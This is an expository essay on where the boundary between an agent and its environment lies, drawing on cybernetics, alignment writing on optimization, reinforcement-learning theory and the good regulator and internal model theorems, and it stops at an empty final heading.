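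Ashby also put himself inside the loop by acting as a trainer in one trial with three units. He pushed magnet 1, and whenever magnet 2 moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which changed the connections. After two such punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way and continued to do so in later tests. Ashby included the trainer, as T, in his diagram of the system because some of the feedback now ran through him. He observed that a trainer who follows a fixed rule could be an obedient assistant or an automatic device. The goal of opposite movement came from Ashby's rule, since the units contributed only their limits and random settings.

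The choice of organism is not always free. Ashby had a good reason to call Unit 1 the "organism" in the two-unit trial, since only Unit 1 had a working stepping switch. If that switch had been locked, the magnets would have stayed at their limits after the reversal. When both units have working switches, this test no longer favours either. A change in a or b can bring the product below 1, so either unit can make up for a fault while the other's switch is locked. The evidence then supports the claim that the pair adapted, but not that one unit adapted to the other. Ashby similarly warned that a property of "the system" belongs to the whole complex of organism and environment, and that it may take detailed examination to find out what each part contributes.

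### Optimization without an optimizer

Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, took this thought further in *The ground of optimization* (2020) and left out the agent. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it on the way. The system has to include everything involved, both what does the optimizing and what is being optimized.

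His simplest case is a ball in a valley. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball might start, and the target is the bottom. If someone shoves the ball as it rolls, it will still reach the bottom. But the system tolerates few other changes. For example, if the ball becomes a cube, it stops where it is.

Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but if a barrier is put across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. The system with the robot is more robust because it reaches the target despite more kinds of disturbance. It is also fragile in new ways. One wrong bit in the robot's memory may leave it inert, and a reversed sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the top.

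The third case is a tree in a sealed block of soil and air. The tree grows towards one of the many shapes it could have at full size, and it can regrow after losing leaves, a branch or even its whole trunk. Flint asks which part does the optimizing and finds no good answer. The DNA is a candidate, but every cell has a copy, and a strand does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects. He calls such a system non-dualistic. He might have allowed a line between the tree and its supplies, since burning the tree ends the growth and removing some of the soil does not. But the tree would still be both the optimizer and the thing being optimized.

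The homeostat fits Flint's definition well. Each configuration consists of four magnet angles and four switch positions, and the target configurations are those in which the magnets rest at the centre and the connections keep them there. The homeostat returns to a target configuration after someone pushes a magnet or turns a switch to a bad position. We can establish this without choosing among the fourteen divisions. Flint's definition also works for a boundary round both torpedo and ship, where the 1943 definition broke down, because the two together move towards a collision from a wide range of starting positions.

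Flint also uses the definition to answer two puzzles from Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water in a small space, but it isn't optimizing anything, because water already outside has no tendency to return. The second puzzle is whether a man's liver is an optimizer with the goal of making him rich, since he needs it to earn money. Flint replies that the man and the economy form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

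The drawback is that a ball rolling downhill counts as an optimizer, as does Taylor's boulder. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence on the grounds that the more interesting optimizers are the ones we call agents. It also says the field has no accepted formal definition.

In a critical review posted beneath Flint's essay, a reviewer argues that he has renamed the attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems theory, and left out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The homeostat can do a little of this, since it settles whichever way round the experimenter connects the wire. But Ashby had pointed out that whether a machine appears to learn depends on which parts the observer includes. Someone who watches only the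 magnets sees one pattern of behaviour replace another, while someone who also watches the switches sees a single machine following fixed laws throughout, like an ordinary stable system. To say that the homeostat learned, one has to count the switches as part of the agent and the reversed wire as part of its environment, so the reviewer's criterion depends on a boundary between agent and environment, which Flint did without.

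Flint does cautiously suggest that one property, retargetability, may point to something like an agent. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells will send the robot to a different spot, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They represent systems as causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, and they want to know which variables are decisions. It isn't clear to them how retargetability (they say "redirectability") could help, since intervening on almost any variable changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Flint could reply that the change must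 also leave an equally robust system with a new target, which breaking the robot's arm doesn't do, even though it changes where the ball ends up. But Ashby's coloured filter meets this stricter condition in every respect except size. Swapping the filter sends the whole machine somewhere else, yet nobody would say that the filter decides where to go. The part of a retargetable system where a small change redirects it may therefore have nothing to do with choosing.

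### Putting the boundary back

Models of rational action usually treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant's later work keeps the separation but treats it as something an observer adds to a description of the world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair of option and state. A small frame can be written as a table, with options as rows and states as columns.

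Suppose, for example, that each connection in a two-unit homeostat has a strength of 2 and may have either sign, and that Unit 1 is the agent. The third row is for Unit 1 with a working stepping switch.

| Connection into Unit 1 | Connection into Unit 2: + | Connection into Unit 2: − |
|---|---|---|
| + | runs away | settles |
| − | settles | runs away |
| stepping switch | settles | settles |

With only the first two rows, Unit 1 cannot ensure that the magnets settle, because that depends on the column. The third row has "settles" in every column, so with the switch working Unit 1 can ensure it. Garrabrant (2020) makes the same point in a set of slides, also called *Cartesian Frames*, using the example of a person who may or may not carry an umbrella. If the person can't see the weather, they can ensure that they have the umbrella, but not that they have it exactly when it rains. Seeing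 the weather adds a row for that policy.

Swapping the rows and columns makes Unit 2 the agent and Unit 1 its environment. Unit 2 then has two options, and neither guarantees that the magnets settle. Locking the switch would reveal the same difference in the hardware. If Unit 2 also gets a stepping switch, the table gains a third column in which every entry is "settles", and swapping rows and columns leaves the table unchanged.

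Garrabrant also proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. An agent observes a fact, in his sense, if it can make its choice depend on that fact, and he shows that this requires each column to lie entirely inside or entirely outside the set of worlds where the fact holds. To control the fact, the agent needs one row entirely inside that set and another entirely outside it, but those two rows would put a world of each kind in every column. A thermostat can both sense and control temperature because it senses the temperature at one moment and changes it at a later one. In a frame whose choices begin at noon, the temperature at noon can be observable and the temperature at one o'clock controllable.

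Frames don't determine which division into agent and environment is correct. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that many frames fit the same set of worlds, and that the theory concerns what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. The homeostat's table would be the same whether settling were Unit 1's goal, Unit 2's, or only that of Ashby, who set the relays to close at 45 degrees.

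## A game-playing program and a person with a stick: moving the boundary

Bateson (1970), in *Form, Substance, and Difference*, asked where the mental system of a blind man tapping his way down a street with a stick ends: at his skin, at the handle, halfway down the stick or at its tip. He called these nonsense questions. On his account, the stick is a pathway that carries differences from the street to the man, and a boundary should not cut a pathway if that leaves something inexplicable. An explanation of how the man walks must therefore include the street, the stick and the man, but an explanation of how he eats his lunch can leave out the stick.

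In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier example from the physicist Niels Bohr of a person with a stick. The stick may or may not be part of the person's means of acting and observing, depending on the activity.

Moving the boundary changes how we describe most of the loop, but not the steps the man takes. If the boundary is his skin, his input is pressure on the palm, his output is a movement of the hand, and the stick is part of his environment. If the boundary includes the stick, his input is contact with the pavement and his output is a sweep of the tip. His policy changes from "stop when the handle jolts" to "stop when the tip hits something". If somebody fits the stick with a soft rubber tip, his surroundings become harder to sense on the first description, while his senses become duller on the second.

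Some conclusions about his goal hold wherever we draw the boundary. Getting down the street without tripping fits both descriptions. He isn't just trying to avoid jolts to his palm, since he could avoid them all by lifting the stick off the ground.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, asked Bateson's question about tools for thinking. They proposed that when part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. In the computer game Tetris, for example, turning a falling shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit.

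Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was there even before he opened the notebook, just as someone with a normal memory believes it before recalling it. Twin Otto is identical from the skin inwards, but his notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he goes there. If we draw the boundary at the skin, both men believe that the museum is at the address in the notebook, and only their surroundings differ. If we include the notebook, they have different beliefs. Either way, both want to visit the museum. Clark and Chalmers prefer the wider boundary because it lets them explain what Otto does more simply, without mentioning the notebook each time.

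One objection is that real thinking is portable, whereas a notebook can get lost. Clark and Chalmers reply that portability matters less than reliable coupling, and that the brain also loses some of its capacities temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness. Requiring reliable coupling helps with a problem in Bateson's rule. The pathways that guide the blind man also run through the street, so a line that cuts none of them encloses the whole loop and doesn't single out an agent within it. The reliability requirement would include a stick that the man always carries and exclude a street that he visits once. But reliability is a matter of degree, and the requirement doesn't specify how much is enough.

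### A game screen that somebody shrinks

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) identifies the problem of the stick in the mathematics of such programs. A program that learns to play a video game usually shrinks the screen image before using it, because the full image has more detail than the program needs. An engineer can count the shrinking as the agent's first processing step or as part of the environment, which then supplies small images.

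The theory of reinforcement learning relies on a quantity called the optimal value function. For a state s and an action a, it is the total reward that the program can expect if it takes a now and plays as well as possible from then on:

Q*(s, a) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …].

Here E is the average over chance events, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The definition requires a state, and the boundary determines what the state is. For example, two full screens might differ by a single pixel and look identical once shrunk, even though one leads to a point and the other doesn't. Q* has a different value for each screen if the agent receives them at full size, but if it receives the shrunken versions, there is only one state, with one value that averages over the two.

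The learning program shrinks each recorded screen, computes an estimate, compares it with the reward and adjusts itself. It does this in the same way whether an engineer counts the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. But many proofs that such a program will perform well depend on that choice, because they assume that the program can represent Q*.

Jiang's smallest example has two contexts, each of which comes up half the time. There is only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other. The program has only one estimate available, 0.5 for both. A standard kind of theorem guarantees that its average reward will be at least

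v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

In this expression, v* is the best possible average reward, which is 0.5 here. C depends on how well the training data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from imperfect fitting, and is 0 because there is only one estimate to choose. ε_approx is the average squared difference between the true values and the program's best available estimate.

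If the boundary keeps the two contexts separate for the agent, the true values are 1 and 0. Then ε_approx is ½(1 − 0.5)² + ½(0 − 0.5)², or 0.25, and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That guarantee is useless because rewards are never negative. If the boundary merges the contexts, the agent sees one context with a random reward averaging 0.5. The estimate is exactly right, so ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. As Jiang points out, nothing can go wrong in this example because the program has no choice to make. Still, the same program in the same situation gets two different guarantees depending on where the boundary is drawn.

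He fixes this by stating the assumptions only in terms of quantities that don't depend on where the boundary is drawn, namely the program's own estimates, and averages over the data it would naturally collect. He now requires the estimate to be right on average for every policy the program might adopt, rather than in every context. The constant 0.5 meets this requirement under both boundaries, and the guarantee under both becomes 0.5 − 2√(C·ε), which here equals 0.5.

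Being right on average isn't enough, though. Suppose both contexts give a reward of 0.5, and the program can estimate these rewards as either 1 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.6. The first pair is right on average but has a mean squared error of 0.25. The second is slightly wrong on average but has an error of only 0.01, so a program that minimises squared error will pick it. Jiang therefore adds a condition on the errors to ensure fitting can find a good estimate. He extends the method to a standard algorithm for problems with many steps, but he doesn't recommend giving up boundary-dependent proofs, which are easier to work with mathematically.

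The values still depend on the boundary, and ordinary data can't always show which description is right. If no context comes up twice, a record of 1s and 0s looks the same whether the reward is fixed for each context or decided by a coin toss. An experimenter who could return the game to an earlier state and replay it might see the difference. But even this intervention requires a decision about the boundary, because "the same state" might mean the same sequence of screens and actions or an exact copy of the computer's memory. If that copy includes the random-number generator, the replay will come out the same every time.

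Jiang also constructs a game in which the best policy changes with the boundary. The game ends in one of two situations, and a different button wins in each. Earlier moves affect the chance that the likelier situation comes up. A learner that can't tell the situations apart should use its earlier moves to raise that chance, then press the button that wins in the likelier one. A player that can tell them apart wins every time, whatever its earlier moves, so those moves are useless as a demonstration to the learner. Anyone who saw only those moves might conclude that the player had no interest in winning.

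### Is agency relative to a frame?

Ashby had already called the line at the skin partly conceptual. Abel and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, make a broader claim about agency, which they describe as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that any measurement of it depends on a "reference frame", a set of four prior commitments. They base these on the conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had proposed:

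- An observer has to decide what is inside the agent. Jiang's result shows that this choice can change the agent's value function and its best policy.
- To judge whether the system is the source of its own actions, the observer needs a set of causal variables. A bird seems to originate its wingbeats, and a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to originate its fall. But the causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues gives an answer only relative to the variables in the model.
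- The observer needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, since a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- The observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A policy that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The examples give good reason to state the frame when making a claim about agency. Abel and colleagues go further and repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A car's speed depends on whether one measures it from the road or from a passing train, but a court deciding whether the driver broke the speed limit has to measure it from the road.

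Bateson's rule fixes the boundary in a similar way. Two people who want to explain how the blind man walks can settle whether the stick matters by taking it away and watching him. Where they draw the boundary depends on their question, but once they agree on it, evidence can help them answer it.

The same goes for goals. An observer might decide in advance that a system has a goal only if it keeps pursuing it despite some obstacles, which rules out a rolling rock. That commitment leads to predictions that turn out true or false. Abel and colleagues could reply that somebody still had to choose this requirement, but somebody also had to decide what counts as a fever, and doctors don't conclude from this that a patient's illness is arbitrary.

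Physics has rules for converting a measurement from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues borrow the term "reference frame" without supplying such rules. They call their argument purely philosophical and acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof that agency depends on one. Jiang's paper supplies a small part of what is missing. The expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of the game is the same under every boundary, but the value of the best policy can change with the boundary.

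The examples also fall short of the general conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that some systems have two plausible choices of causal variables that give opposite verdicts, and that many systems count as adaptive in one frame but not in another. For other systems, the verdict might be the same in every plausible frame, which would be worth knowing. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but one suggestion they take from Dennett is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour.

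### Looking for the boundary in the statistics

The choice would be easier if the data showed where the agent stops. One proposal uses Markov blankets, a concept from probability theory. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for a set A if, once B is known, A gives no further information about anything outside A and B.

For example, let K be whether there is a kerb ahead, J whether the blind man's stick jolts, and N whether a nerve in his palm fires. Suppose there is a kerb half the time, J matches K 90 per cent of the time, and N matches J 90 per cent of the time. The nerve then fires 82 per cent of the time when there is a kerb (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 18 per cent of the time when there isn't, so its firing carries information about the kerb. But when the stick jolts, the nerve fires 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is a kerb. The jolt is therefore a blanket between the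 nerve and the kerb.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used such blankets to draw the boundary between living things and their surroundings. His blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's membrane or an animal's sense organs and muscles would be natural candidates.

Suppose we record the jolt separately at the tip of the stick and at the handle, and each link in the chain depends only on the one before it. Then both jolts are Markov blankets. The jolt at the tip separates the kerb from everything further up the chain, and the jolt at the handle separates the nerve from everything further down. The statistics allow a boundary at either end of the stick, so they don't answer Bateson's questions.

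A blanket is also symmetric, so if the jolt separates the nerve from the kerb, it also separates the kerb from the nerve. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states doesn't help, because anyone who swaps inside and outside can swap those labels too. A blanket around a thermostat is also a blanket around the rest of the room, so it gives us no reason to call one side the agent rather than the other.

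Another problem arises when the man acts. Suppose his hand pushes the stick half the time, there is a kerb half the time, and the stick moves only if he pushes and nothing blocks it. If the stick is still, the chance of a kerb is two in three. If we also learn that he is pushing, the kerb is certain. So the hand's state tells us something about the kerb even when we know what the stick is doing, which means the stick's movement is not a blanket between them. A defender can reply that the push belongs in the blanket, as an active state, and that the inside is the man's brain. Once we know both the push and the stick's movement, his intention to push tells us nothing more about the kerb. This repairs the example, but only by moving the boundary inwards from the stick to the hand.

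The most common objection is that rocks have Markov blankets too. The usual reply is that a rock loses its blanket when somebody hits it with a hammer, while an injured animal heals. That difference is real, but finding a blanket doesn't reveal it, because the difference lies in how the animal maintains its boundary.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, objects that a blanket found at one moment doesn't determine which thing at the next moment is the same thing. His examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid, occupying different cells as they go. When two gliders collide and one emerges, a method that examines each moment separately can't establish which of them, if either, has survived. Biehl finds this problem in Friston's account of living organisms,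 at least as it stood at the time. To attribute a goal to something, an observer has to know which earlier and later actions belong to it.

Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. Such a pattern has its identity over time built in. He concedes that soap bubbles also qualify, so an agent must have something more. His thesis formally defines action and perception, but not pursuing a goal.

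Another way to look for a boundary is to measure integrated information, an idea that began in attempts to define consciousness. One measures how far the present state of a group of variables constrains the group's past and future, and how much of that constraint is lost when the group is cut in two at its weakest point. This loss, written Φ, is zero if the group consists of two unconnected parts. This approach draws the boundary around the group with the highest Φ.

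Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, tried this on three units in a loop, where the environment affects a sensor, the sensor affects a motor, and the motor affects the environment. The motor also affects the sensor directly, and the researchers varied the strength of this connection. When it was weak, all three units together had the highest Φ. When it was strong, the sensor responded mostly to the motor, and those two alone had the highest Φ. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary shifted back and forth as the units changed state. This resembles the blind man picking up his stick and putting it down again.

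Aguilera and colleagues suggest that this shifting is a mark of agency and propose a measure of it. Let ΔΦ be the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of all three units. The measure is

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.1, A is 0. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, A is 0.1.

The researchers tested the measure on simulated agents evolved to stay on the lit square of a two-square world. The light switched squares at random, on average once every 32 steps. At most strengths of the connection to the environment, most of the best agents had an A of zero, meaning they did the task without a shifting boundary. Most scored above zero only when the strength was around 1. The researchers speculate that the task was possible but not easy at that strength, so an agent had to filter a noisy signal.

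The calculation compares boundaries only after somebody has chosen the variables. The modellers had already divided this world into a sensor, a motor and an environment, and other units might have given other boundaries. Biehl adds that integrated information was designed for networks inside an agent, such as a brain, not for finding agents in a wider world. Φ also does not identify what an agent is trying to do. In the two-square world, the goal of staying in the light came from the fitness function, the score the researchers used to decide which agents would reproduce.

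## A doorstop and a two-state heater: does successful regulation show a model or a goal?

A heater can keep a room within a degree of 20°C all winter, and a wooden wedge can keep a door open for years. It would be useful if this success revealed something about what is inside them. For example, if nothing could regulate a room without a model of it, an observer who saw a steady temperature could infer that the heater contained one. Several theorems, the first proved in 1970, seem to allow this inference.

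### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that making a model is a necessary part of regulation and not just a helpful one. They considered a system whose state varies at random, a regulator that responds with an action, and an outcome that depends on both. Regulation is successful, in their sense, when the outcome is as predictable as possible. They measured this by the entropy

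H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it is higher when many outcomes are about equally likely.

Suppose half the days are cold and half are mild, and a heater can run high or low. The table gives the resulting room temperature.

| Heater | Cold day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 10 | 20 |

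A regulator that runs the heater high on cold days and low on mild ones always keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If it tosses a coin on cold days instead, the room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and at 10 degrees the rest, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that minimises the entropy therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators takes only one action in each state.

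That is the whole theorem. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. But the mapping may send every state to the same action. If the heater's low setting gave 12 degrees in any weather, as it might in a deep cellar, the best regulator would leave the heater on low all year, and nobody could learn about the weather by watching the regulator. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on an AI alignment forum, makes this objection and concludes that the theorem is about random variables and entropy, not models. The word "every" in the 1970 title is also too strong, since Conant and Ashby admit that unnecessarily complex regulators can be just as successful.

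The theorem is even less informative about goals. If a thermostat reliably holds a living room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, the room's temperature has very low entropy. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth, one reader imagines streets that tend to fill up with rubbish, where a regulator that does nothing counts as good because the result is very predictable. Another reader replies that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular. This is a fair defence of Conant and Ashby's definition, but it means that their theorem can't show which outcome anybody wanted. Wentworth shows how to turn any goal with a numerical score into an entropy, by attaching more coin tosses to worse outcomes, but somebody still has to supply the score.

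Wentworth's repaired theorem is more relevant to models. It applies to a regulator that receives some information early, keeps only a summary of it, and later finds out which task it faces. For example, a caretaker reads the weather forecast in the evening, makes a note, and learns the next morning whether the hall is booked for a lecture or a dance. If, whenever two forecasts imply different weather, they call for different heating for at least one of these events, then the note has to distinguish between them, and the caretaker needs something like a model of the weather. But the note has to be equally useful for both events, so nobody could tell from it which one he will be heating the hall for.

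### A diagram without a loop

*A Straightforward Explanation* diagrams the theorem with arrows from the system to the regulator and from both to the outcome, and none running back. Richard Kennaway objects in the comments that an ordinary thermostat senses the outcome, the room's temperature, and not the weather that disturbs it. He concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat or any other controller that senses the variable it controls.

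The post's author replies that the loop can be unrolled in time, with a separate copy of the diagram for each moment. The current temperature affects the heater's next action, which affects the temperature after that, so no arrow has to point backwards. Kennaway answers that a thermostat has no natural time step and that the unrolled diagram is endless. He argues that anyone reasoning about it has to use the fact that it repeats, and is then using a loop again without admitting it. Another commenter thinks a time step is harmless as long as it is much shorter than the delay before the heat reaches the sensor.

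The commenter is probably right that short steps lose little, but unrolling the loop does not save the theorem's conclusion about models. Within each step, the thermostat responds to the last temperature, so that temperature has to count as the system. The theorem then implies only that the simplest optimal thermostat takes one definite action at each temperature, which a thermostat with crossed wires also does. The proof also takes the probabilities of the system's states as given, but in a loop the thermostat's earlier actions affect which temperatures occur. Wentworth himself says the 1970 theorem is trivial for feedback control.

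Conant and Ashby had considered regulators that respond to errors. They drew a second diagram in which the disturbance reaches the regulator only through the system, and held that the theorem also covers this case. But they thought such regulation inferior because the regulator can respond only after an error occurs. Their example was a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A thermometer in the cow's brain shows a rise in temperature with no fall before it, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The cow needs the brain centre that responds to a drop in blood temperature only if this earlier response fails.

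### The internal model principle

A controller can nevertheless remove a lasting error completely without sensing its cause. In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham showed that, at least in linear systems, this has roughly two requirements if the controller is to remove the error completely even when the system's parameters change a little. It must use feedback, and it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that this result, the internal model principle, is related to Conant and Ashby's slogan but more rigorous.

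The thermostat whose heater keeps climbing while any error remains is a simple case. Its output h obeys

dh/dt = c·(r − T),

where r is the dial setting, T the room's temperature and c a positive constant. Once the error is zero, h stays constant, just as steady weather does. It settles at a different level for each outdoor temperature, so an observer could work out the outdoor temperature from the heater. If the outdoor temperature instead rises and falls every day, this thermostat leaves an error. To cancel the change exactly, the heater's output has to rise and fall with a 24-hour period while the error is zero. A controller that receives only the error gets no signal at that point, so it has to produce the daily rhythm by itself.

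Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a more general version that needs no linear equations. It has four assumptions:

- From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches states in which the outside process determines everything else.
- Regulation is perfect, so no error remains in those states.
- Outside events affect the controller only when the system is off target.
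- Someone who watched only the controller for long enough could tell the states of the outside process apart.

The controller then changes in step with the outside process and has a different state for each state of that process. The outside process influences the controller, but not the reverse. Wonham compares the outside process to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an attentive but passive audience.

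These assumptions exclude many ordinary controllers. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that a controller that has to hold a noisy system within a margin must keep reacting while the system is inside it, which violates the third assumption. They also find it hard to justify requiring that each state of the outside process determine the state of everything else. Without this requirement, they can still prove that the controller models something, but it models the whole system, including itself.

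The word "model" is also ambiguous here. Kennaway had argued that precise temperature control needs only a standard device called a PID controller, which responds to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and that such a device contains no model. Wonham counts the part that accumulates the error as an internal model of a constant signal. They agree about how the device works, but Kennaway means by "model" something that predicts how much heat the room will need, while Wonham requires only matching dynamics. *The Internal Model Principle*, another forum post, points out that if the controller models the environment in this sense, the environment also models the controller. The principle therefore doesn't show which of them is regulating, and it takes the target as given.

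### What a heater can be said to believe

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does apply to feedback loops, with far fewer assumptions. The tradeoff is that the model belongs partly to the observer.

They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that move in steps. The agent is in some state x and the environment in some state y. At each step the agent takes an action a(x), which depends only on its state. The environment then moves to a new state y′ and sends back a sensor reading o, and the agent moves to a new state x′:

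(y′, o) = e(y, a(x)) and x′ = u(x, o).

The functions e and u describe how the two machines work. The agent is a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its current state, and the environment is a Mealy machine, whose output can also depend on the input it has just received. Virgo and colleagues make this choice so that an action and the response to it fit into one step.

An observer then chooses a good set G of the pairs (x, y) that count as success. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if some non-empty regulating set R lies inside G and is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

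Suppose a heater is on or off and the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The heater then reads the new temperature, switches off at 21, switches on at 19 and otherwise stays as it is. The good set consists of all pairs of heater state and room temperature in which the room is from 19 to 21 degrees. Four of these pairs form a regulating set.

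| Now | Room moves to | Heater | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 19 | 20 | stays on | on, 20 |
| on, 20 | 21 | switches off | off, 21 |
| off, 21 | 20 | stays off | off, 20 |
| off, 20 | 19 | switches on | on, 19 |

Every pair in the last column also appears in the first, so the set is forward-closed. The internal model principle doesn't cover this heater, because the heater has to react to temperatures that are already on target.

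The belief map lists, for each state of the agent, the environment states that appear with it in R. Here "on" means that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" means that it is at 20 or 21. The observer may treat these as the heater's beliefs because they change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heat will expect 20 or 21. If the thermometer then shows 21, that person will know the exact temperature. The heater switches to "off", which means 20 or 21, so its belief is less precise but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, but not beliefs that rule out what the evidence supports. If "on" meant only 19, the belief would be false as soon as the room reached 20 with the heater still on.

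The normative map does the same for the good set, G. For each state of the agent, it lists the environment states that count as success, which in the example are 19, 20 and 21 for both "on" and "off". The main theorem is that, for a given G and R, an agent is a good regulator exactly when its beliefs are consistent in the sense above, always lie within its norms, and are non-empty in at least one state. The proof is short because the belief map contains the same information as R, and the normative map the same information as G.

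The theorem shows that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, but not that the regulator contains a separate part that represents the environment, or that this interpretation is the most useful one. It currently covers deterministic machines that move in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to systems with chance events is not straightforward.

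Being a good regulator in this sense requires only that the system stays in the good set if it starts in the right place. The system doesn't have to recover when something pushes it out, so anyone who wants to know whether the heater copes with an open window has to include the window in the environment.

### The room's beliefs about the heater

An observer can also read the four pairs from the room's side. A room at 19 degrees "believes" that the heater is on, a room at 21 "believes" that it is off, and a room at 20 is undecided. If heat then arrives, the room warms to 21 and the heater switches off, so the room's "belief" is correct. If no heat arrives, the room cools to 19 and the heater switches on, so its "belief" is again correct. The observer could add that the room's goal is to have the heater on at 19 and off at 21.

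This swap also exchanges the two types of machine. The room becomes the Moore machine and the heater becomes the Mealy machine, which now has to respond to the temperature at the start of each step. The heater's rule must therefore change. If the heater is on and the room starts the step at 20, the heater now switches off, because the room is about to reach 21. With this change, the pairs follow each other in the same order as before. Virgo and colleagues say that nothing about a Moore machine is inherently agent-like. They acknowledge that their definition calls only the agent a good regulator, although it treats agent and environment alike apart from the machine types. They explain that the definition describes a stance an observer takes, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

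### The doorstop

Suppose a doorstop, which has only one state, holds a door open in a corridor where wind sometimes blows. The good set and a regulating set both contain the states in which the door is open. By the theorem, an observer can interpret the doorstop as having a model of the door and the wind, however complicated the wind is. Under this interpretation, the doorstop's single state corresponds to an unchanging belief that the door is open, with or without wind. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't think it should necessarily be taken seriously.

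As a contrasting case, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. His success depends on his beliefs changing with the evidence. Many simple robots and simulated creatures fall in between, partly tracking their surroundings and partly relying on them. Researchers have cited such creatures, which do their tasks with no apparent model, as counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. Virgo and colleagues can accept these examples because their theorem permits trivial models, but this also means that an observer cannot tell from successful regulation alone whether a system's model is more than trivial.

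The definition also doesn't require the agent to make any difference. A picture on the wall next to the door also has a single state, and if the observer counts the doorstop as part of the environment, the picture is a good regulator of the door. Taking the picture down would show that it wasn't holding the door open, but the definition describes how the system moves when nobody interferes, so it can't distinguish the picture from the doorstop.

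### Removing the observer

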